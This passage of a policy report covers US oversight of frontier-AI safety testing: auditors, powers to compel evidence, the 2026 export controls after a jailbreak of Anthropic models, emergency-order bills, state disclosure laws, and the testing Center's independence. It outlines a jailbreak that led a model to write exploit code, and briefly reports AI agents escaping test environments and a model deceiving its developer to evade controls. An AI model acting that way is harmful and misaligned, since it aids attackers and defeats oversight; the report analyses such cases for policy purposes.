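- Assign auditors where several are qualified, choosing at random among those without a conflict. Where only one or two are qualified, the government could approve the company's choice and any later dismissal. A levy on developers could pay the fees, much as listed companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB.
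- Re-test a sample of each auditor's findings without warning. The Center is the natural place for this, and it would need far fewer people than testing every release. The government should not leave all the re-tests to other IVOs, which may hope for the same treatment when their turn comes.
- Publish the auditors' failures, with names, once the company has fixed any dangerous fault. Boards and insurers could then avoid auditors who miss things.
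- Revoke licences, and have smaller penalties for lesser failures. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms were left to audit most large American companies, and a regulator with so few can hardly afford to close another. With two or three IVOs the problem would be worse. Fines, a ban on new clients or a period of supervised work would be easier to impose, and Congress could add them to the bill.

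## Legal powers to demand evidence and act on it

Even a good auditor can't make an AI company fix a model or withdraw it. If the Center asks the company behind the 300 failed attempts for its transcripts and the company refuses, what happens next depends on whether the government has four legal powers: to require tests, to obtain records and access to the model, to protect what it obtains, and to act on what it finds. Congress can grant any of these without the others, but a power to demand records is of little use if the company never ran the test, and it is dangerous to let officials stop a release when they can't get good evidence.

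### Federal law today

No federal statute requires a company to red-team a frontier model or to let the government do so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can sue a company that lies about its tests, but it cannot sue a company for deception if the company runs no tests and makes no claims about them.

Several federal bodies can compel companies to hand over records, but the Center isn't one of them. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas. The FTC can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC could probably ask about jailbreaks in the same way, though it has few people who could judge the answers. Congress didn't design these powers to provide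 access to models, so a demand for a working version of an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, would probably end up in court.

Federal law is strongest on keeping what companies hand over confidential. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information from requesters. Both laws cover what companies give the Center now, but neither stops the government from using the information against the company that supplied it.

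No statute lets an official stop a model because it did badly on a safety test. To get evidence or act on it, officials have had to adapt laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. One section allows the President to demand reports and records, by subpoena if necessary. Under Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests.

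The order required companies to report their tests but did not require them to run any. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to give the government only the results of tests it had chosen to do. The order did not authorize Commerce to run its own attacks on the model or to delay a release.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. BIS hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report. Critics had argued that Congress passed the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software, but no court had settled the question by then.

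In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to force Anthropic to supply its models without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Act is a poor foundation for a testing system because one administration can use it to collect safety tests and the next can use it to remove a company's restrictions.

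### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could access either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

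The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

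The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the order came only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It pointed out that government testers, UK AISI and others had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

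Anthropic's best evidence came later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it in a few days by running the same requests on other models. The Center, which had apparently tested the model shortly before, was the obvious office to do that, but no law required the Secretary to ask it.

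Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used these private letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

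Both grounds were doubtful for a model that customers use over the internet. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and BIS had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreign person.

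The order was also poorly suited to the danger. Export law depends on who receives a technology, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could legally have kept selling the model to any American without fixing the jailbreak.

The dispute ended in negotiation. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns (Fortune, 2026). On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export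 restrictions*).

The 99% figure covers only Amazon's technique. According to Anthropic, the Center tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the Center did hold that view of the old safeguards, its findings give the original order little support.

A week before the controls ended, Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the export statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The withdrawal left the court little to cancel, so Commerce could try the same legal theory again, and other developers have to plan for that.

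On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to help government testers, and computing power for their research. It described this as an extension of earlier work. These promises are useful, but Anthropic can withdraw them, and no other developer has to match them.

### Emergency orders and court orders

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a release, while Anthropic proposed a framework that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The bills that followed are narrower, dealing mostly with emergencies.

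The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too close to allow that. This order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

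Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic had to work these out in meetings in June. The company could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violations would be crimes and, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, carry up to ten years in prison.

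On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would probably not have justified such an order. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help isn't "otherwise publicly available", and other models on the market could do the same thing. On Sacks's account, the jailbreak might have justified one. Either way, the Secretary would have had to argue in writing that the model added danger, which testers can assess.

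The bill would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That may not rule out another order like the June one, because Commerce could say it was acting on the risk of diversion to foreign spies. Congress could prevent this by stating that safety grounds alone don't bring remote use of a model under export controls.

The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents. These are theft of or unauthorized access to weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to look for it. A red team breaking every safeguard would therefore not be an incident. Large developers would separately have to report catastrophic risks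 arising from their models, but the company would judge whether a bad test result amounted to such a risk. Failure to report could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. Commerce would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

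Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the outside evaluators, Hashim reports. Judges already interpret statutes for themselves, but they usually give weight to an expert agency's findings of fact. A judge with no technical staff might have to decide independently whether 300 failed attempts show that a safeguard works. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

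A company spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). A court is harder to pressure than a Cabinet secretary, has to give reasons, and can act within days in an emergency. But the government would need to prove that a disaster was imminent before it could stop anything, and it might need access that the company controls to get the evidence. Delay matters most for a model with published weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

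A mistaken order also does harm. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about 12 weeks and Fable 5.1 after about ten, so a 90-day order could last for the whole period in which a model is the company's newest. The FRONTIER Act handles both dangers better than the draft does, because it starts with a short suspension and requires a hearing soon afterwards. It would be better still if it set a deadline for the hearing, such as ten days, and required the Secretary to get the Center's written assessment before issuing any final order.

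### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a government testing programme. The Energy Secretary would set up the programme, which would include classified tests and red-teaming. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

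This is the strongest proposal on access. The company with the 300 attempts could hardly refuse to supply transcripts if refusing would block its launch. But the bill makes release depend only on taking part, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. The sponsors left permanent rules to a plan that the Energy Secretary would send to Congress.

The bill would also give the government more access than most tests need. Evaluators can usually work on the company's own servers, and each copy of the weights kept in a government building is another copy that a foreign state could steal. A statute could require "the least access sufficient to test the claim" and make weights available only with a written explanation of why less access would not be enough.

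| Proposal | Who must undergo testing or assessment | Who gets access | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, with the fullest assessment for very large ones | Private auditors and IVOs | An emergency order from the Secretary, which a court can review |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers the draft covers | Private evaluators who register with Commerce | A court order, if Commerce proves an imminent danger |
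| Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The Energy Department | Nothing automatic; the ban on release applies to refusing the tests |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Nobody | The Center, if the company agrees | Nothing under the bill |

### Barring regulators from using what companies share

H.R. 9363 takes the opposite approach and is meant to make voluntary sharing as safe as possible for companies. Under the June draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), information that a developer gave the Center would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the Center could not make it public without the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity" of the company related to that information.

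The case for this bar is that companies choose what to show the Center. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it the design of their safeguards and lists of known weaknesses, which helped its testers find serious faults. After June 2026, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to share nothing that might lead to another letter from Lutnick. Engineers also speak more freely when a frank answer can't be used to block their company's launch.

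In a well-known precedent from aviation, pilots and controllers send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally doesn't use them to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. The reports have exposed hazards that inspectors would have missed. But the FAA can also inspect aircraft, demand records and ground a fleet on evidence it gathers itself. Under H.R. 9363, the Center would have no way to get the evidence except through the protected channel.

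Read literally, the bar would stop Commerce from restricting a new model on the basis of a company's report to the Center that the model can take over a power grid's control systems and that its safeguards fail. It would not have stopped the June order, because the evidence for it came from Amazon, apparently through senior officials, and not from Anthropic through the Center. Officials could therefore act on a third party's account of a jailbreak but not on the developer's own test data, which would usually be better evidence.

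A company could also share information to keep regulators from using it. If it told the Center everything it knew about a fault, it could argue that any later rule on that fault unlawfully used the information. The bill preserves existing duties to report to regulators, so a state could probably still use information it received under its own law. The text doesn't settle whether the bar covers findings the Center makes itself using access the company provided. The company and the Center would disagree over whether such a finding came from the company's information or the Center's own work.

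Congress has written narrower bars before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 stopped governments from using shared threat data to regulate the companies that shared it, but allowed the data to inform new rules on cyber threats. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 left agencies free to use information they obtained independently. H.R. 9363 could borrow both exceptions and add one for imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would still prohibit fines based on a company's voluntary disclosures, the protection that matters most for candour. The bar should cover only voluntary disclosures, because a company legally required to hand over its transcripts needs no incentive to do so.

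Some companies would still share less under a narrower bar. That is a drawback while sharing is voluntary, and a good reason to pair the change with a duty to provide at least the basic facts about each test.

### State disclosure laws and preemption

California has the most developed disclosure law in force. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) lists the law's main elements as public safety frameworks, risk disclosures and whistleblower protections.

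A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

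Anthropic supported the bill partly because, under it, companies could be fined for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. This improves on a voluntary policy, which a company can ignore without penalty. But the company still writes the framework, and the law gives California no right to the transcripts or the model. A summary that reported 300 attempts, no successes and "robust" safeguards might well satisfy the law.

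New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties are similar, but companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside audits, and incident reporting. Those duties make up most of SB 53 and RAISE. An earlier House draft, from June 2026, would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and injury, as well as rules on how people use AI and laws protecting children.

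Federal duties would replace much of what the states lost. Large developers would still publish frameworks and report incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations. The regular summaries of internal risk have no exact federal equivalent, though large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use when they arose. The bill has no section on whistleblowers. California's protections might survive as employment law, but a company could argue that those protections are part of a preempted transparency scheme. An engineer who knows that the report on the 300 attempts is misleading needs to be sure of that protection before speaking up.

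A single national form would save companies work and make their reports easier to compare, but states would lose the ability to raise their standards when Congress doesn't. Anthropic's draft goes further than the FRONTIER Act because its wording would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The company has said it will revise that part. Whatever scope Congress chooses, it should let state duties continue until the matching federal ones begin, because otherwise companies could have neither set of duties for a year or more.

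### The European Commission's powers

American developers that sell in Europe already face a regulator with all four powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including adversarially, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026.

The Commission can demand documents and information, and fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company then has to provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, and this can include access to source code. Officials have to keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission can require fixes, restrict a model's sale or order its recall.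 Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a company's offer to fix a risk binding, which the Center could not do with Anthropic's promises of June 30.

The Commission has only begun to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market.

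European officials could lawfully demand evidence about an American model that American officials can only request. But confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can pass on, so European access gives the Center little direct help.

### Trade secrets, searches, speech and due process

Congress could give the Center similar powers, but the Constitution would affect how it wrote them.

Trade secrets are a form of property, so the government may have to pay for destroying their value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing data a pesticide maker had given to regulators could be a taking that required compensation if the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data, but not if the company had notice by then that officials might disclose it. A testing statute should therefore specify, before companies hand anything over, what the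 government may publish and with whom it may share the rest.

The Fourth Amendment restricts surprise inspections more than demands for records. An agency can usually demand relevant documents without a warrant if the company can challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business that refused them. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, and AI development probably isn't one yet. Congress could authorize inspection warrants, which judges can grant on a lower standard than criminal warrants.

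Rules that make a company speak can violate the First Amendment. Courts generally accept duties to disclose plain facts about a product but are more suspicious of duties to publish opinions on contested subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to state the number of attempts, the testers' hours and the version tested looks fairly safe, but a requirement to publish a judgment on whether the model threatens civilisation would be easier to challenge. Confidential reports to the Center would still raise some First Amendment problems, though fewer than public ones.

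A court ruling in August 2026 clarified the limits on the government's power to punish a company. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using them. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight the ruling.

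According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government must normally warn a company before labeling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. The government may act first only in a genuine emergency. The district court relied partly on a decision issued nine days earlier by the federal appeals court in Washington, which would hear appeals against the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. The bill fits the district court's standard well because it generally requires notice first, with an exception when the danger is too close.

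The case also shows why letting the developer reply improves the evidence. The Pentagon's whole written justification was a four-page memo, and the Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during a military operation. But Anthropic had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them, and the government later stopped defending the claim. Officials can misunderstand a jailbreak report just as badly. Asking the developer for a written answer within 48 hours would catch some of those mistakes before millions of customers lost access.

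## Independence, publication and reporting to Congress

Even a careful finding has no effect if the people who decide never see it, or see only a softened version. Suppose the Center tests the model behind the 300 failed attempts, makes 300 attempts of its own, and gets prohibited hacking help three times. An official could change the summary to "no universal jailbreak found", which may be true but hides the three successes. The official could also withhold the report, or read it and ignore it. The public would then know no more than if the Center had never run the test, but the company could still announce that the government had tested its model.

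Congress has faced this problem with weapons testing. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that in 1986 Congress put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of live-fire tests, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The Center has no comparable protection. No statute makes it an independent division of the Commerce Department, although the AP describes it as one.

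### What happened to the Center in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center, then replaced him within days. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" of the new director, Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. This is plausible because Anthropic was then in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Commerce didn't give it as the reason.

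In May, Transformer reports, Commerce removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

The evidence that officials halted the Center's reports in June comes mainly from unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the account they gave the Wall Street Journal. They said administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. The officials were reportedly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the account, saying only that the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

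The order, which Trump signed on June 2, invites companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, says that under the order the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency will develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director will decide when to share the assessments with developers, so developers may not learn of faults they need to fix.

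The halt was partial, since the Center and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites a report that the Center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center to publish such findings "as appropriate". Security is a weak reason for withholding them, since attackers gain nothing from knowing how often a model repeats Communist Party talking points.

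Fall resigned in July after three months. Commerce confirmed the resignation, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna cites reports that the White House forced Fall out, which Commerce's account doesn't support. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the Center still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

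In August, Representative Khanna asked why the White House had removed the directors and blocked the reports. In a letter dated August 3, five Democrats asked who evaluates models, who decides what to do about them, and how a company can contest a decision (U.S. Senate, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three of the Center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the Center. In November, two former officials told the AP that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally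 to a White House office. The two reports cite different people and largely agree, so some arrangement like this probably exists, although all the sources are anonymous.

There is good evidence that the Center's leadership was unstable and that officials stopped at least some publication. Critics told the AP they feared someone might alter test results, but none of these accounts claims that anyone did.

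### Whether working for the White House helps

The AP also reports the opposite view, that working closer to the President could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos and Fable gives this view some support, because the Center's tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. If its staff had been in those meetings, they could have checked whether weaker models were able to produce the same exploit.

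British experience also suggests that access to political leaders is useful. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer finds that the institute has more influence across government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Companies still publish the institute's findings in their system cards, so a testing office can be close to political leaders and still have its findings made public.

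The American arrangement is riskier because Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop publication, would now supervise some of the people who produce the findings. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI security, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. If the Center depends on one official for its influence, it could lose that influence when he is overruled or loses his job. The President requested a larger budget for the Center before the October plan, so the request doesn't show that the new arrangement helps the Center get funding.

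H.R. 9363 offers a better way to get the same access, because the Center's director could advise the White House without working for it. Under the House Science Committee's June draft, the White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office.

### What H.R. 9363 would let the Center publish

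The June draft of the bill says the director must publish the standards and guidelines that the Center helps to develop, but "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The director would have no fixed term and would answer to the Secretary of Commerce. Because the secretary could lawfully order the director not to publish any evaluations, the bill would not have prevented the June halt.

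The draft also bars the Center from making public any information that a company provided for the Center's work, unless the company consents. Suppose the company with the 300 failed attempts gave the Center early access, then refused consent after the Center succeeded three times.

| Information | Could the Center publish it without consent? |
|---|---|
| The fact that it tested the model | Probably, once the company has announced the model |
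| Its own result of three successes in 300 attempts | Probably, but the company could object |
| The company's result of no successes in 300 attempts | No, unless the company has already published it |
| The design of the filter that failed | No |
| The company's reply and planned fix | No |
| A new test of the released product through an ordinary customer account | Very likely |

The Center's own count matters most. The Center produced it, so on a natural reading the company didn't provide it. But the company could argue that every answer from an unreleased model is information it supplied. Even if the company is wrong, the Center might hesitate to publish, because the company could refuse access to its next model.

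Retesting the released product would avoid most of the legal problem, but the results would come too late to inform the decision to release it. The Center needs no permission to test models with published weights, so the bill would make it easier to publish unfavorable results about Chinese models than about most American ones.

The drafting also has a smaller gap. The permission to publish covers evaluations under one paragraph of the director's duties, but testing under voluntary agreements falls under another. A company might therefore claim that results from tests under its agreement can't be published. The claim is weak because the first paragraph covers any American frontier system, but adding one cross-reference would remove the doubt.

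Congress could state in law that the government owns the results of its own tests, and require the director to publish the version tested, the access and hours the testers had, the number of attempts and successes, and whether the company had fixed the fault. The company could have two weeks to point out errors and trade secrets, but could not veto publication. Some companies might then share less, so the publication requirement would work best alongside a legal requirement to give access.

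### A fixed term or a separate agency

Congress might also try to protect the director with a fixed term and a rule against removal without good cause. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had that protection until June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck it down 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the President must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power. An agency exercises that power when it carries out a law "against private parties", for example by making binding rules or suing companies.

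The Center does neither, and H.R. 9363 would give its director no regulatory or enforcement power. The Court left open how far Congress can protect offices without executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court also didn't settle the question for "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. Earlier cases had allowed some protection for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. The Center's director might qualify, so removal protection for the director has some chance of surviving in court.

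That chance would shrink if Congress let the Center demand records or stop a release, because those are clearly executive powers. Congress therefore has to choose between giving the Center these powers and having a director whom the President can't dismiss.

The Federal Reserve's exemption is unlikely to help the Center. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided with the Reserve's governors by five votes to four. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the majority placed the Reserve among bodies that don't exercise executive power. The Court also relied on the Reserve's distinct history, which goes back to the early national banks, but the Center dates from 2023 and has no such history.

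Congress can still set a term for the post, though a term wouldn't prevent removal. The FBI's director has a ten-year term, but presidents have dismissed directors early. A term at least makes an early dismissal conspicuous. Congress could also require Senate confirmation, which would let senators ask a candidate about publication but might leave the post vacant for even longer.

Making the Center a separate agency would free it from the Commerce Secretary and from Commerce's mission of promoting growth, but not from the President. A board with members from both parties might resist pressure better than one director. The board should have to publish its findings unless a majority votes to withhold them and explains why. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a board acts, but that requirement should not apply to publishing test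 results, because a minority could then block bad news.

The Court did allow Congress to create independent agencies that assist Congress itself. A testing office in the legislative branch would be beyond the President's control. It couldn't license auditors or issue orders, but it could test products on the market and models with published weights. It would also compete with the Center for the few people who can do the work, so it makes more sense as a fallback if the executive branch stops testing or reporting honestly.

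### Duties to publish and report

A duty to publish applies to whoever runs the Center, but officials can still disobey it. The law requires the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to post the annual reports it sends to Congress. In 2026, according to Defense News, the office put all of them, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

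Even so, the legal duty allowed Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross to remind the Pentagon of its obligation and demand an answer. Budd, writing about the Center, could only ask the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

A law for the Center could set a deadline for each report, list the facts it must contain, and require written reasons for withholding anything. Classified details would go in an annex for the relevant committees, whose members could compare it with the public version to check whether officials had classified information only because it was embarrassing.

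Direct reports to committees would make quiet changes much harder. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the Internal Revenue Service, already sends reports to Congress that the tax commissioner and the Treasury may not review first. The Center's director could likewise send the committees each serious finding on the day the Secretary gets it. H.R. 9363 would instead have the Secretary write one report a year on new AI capabilities that affect national security. The three successes might appear in it, but in the Secretary's words and perhaps a year late. The draft's consent rule forbids making company information public, but that shouldn't stop the Center from showing it to a committee in confidence.

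A president might object that subordinates can't report to Congress without his approval. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove officials, but its emphasis on a single chain of command would strengthen the objection.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could check whether the system works. The President can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. Members of Congress can request a review by letter, as Democrats did over staffing at the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. GAO could compare the testers' drafts with the published reports and ask who made each change. Its reviews usually take many months, so they would expose a pattern of interference but come too late to save a particular finding. Congress should probably combine a duty to publish, same-day reports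 to committees and a yearly GAO review of everything withheld. None of these depends on limiting the President's power to remove the director.

### What attackers could learn

Publishing the prompts used in the three successful attacks could help other attackers, and readers don't need them to judge the result. They need the number of attempts and successes, the severity, the hours testers spent and whether the company has fixed the fault. An attacker might still use these published results to choose the weakest model. This is a real drawback, though a determined attacker can identify that model by trying several.

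The Center could often delay publishing the details that would help attackers most. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw to its maker and publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Some attacks work on several companies' AI models, so the Center would need to warn every affected developer before publishing the method. If a model's weights are public, the developer can't fix the copies people already have, so the Center might publish the attack's success rate but never the method.

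Some findings should stay classified. If a model supplies a missing step in making a chemical weapon, even naming the step could do harm. The public version could state that the model raised a serious chemical risk and describe what the company did about it.

A Defense Department official gave a broader reason for removing the weapons reports, saying adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Harmless details can add up to something dangerous, and AI makes them easier to combine. The Center should therefore check new reports against what it has already published. But this argument could justify withholding almost anything, so officials should have to show how it applies to particular details.

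Secrecy also harms defenders, because a hospital choosing an AI agent, for example, can't use a warning in a classified annex. Budd points out that the Center's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and that outside researchers build on published findings.

### Whether Congress would understand the finding

Suppose a committee receives the Center's result. The company truthfully testifies that its safeguards stopped 99% of the Center's attacks (297 of 300). A tester from the Center testifies that, at the same 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Committee staff need to recognise that the two statements are compatible, and then ask whether real attackers could easily make 100 attempts.

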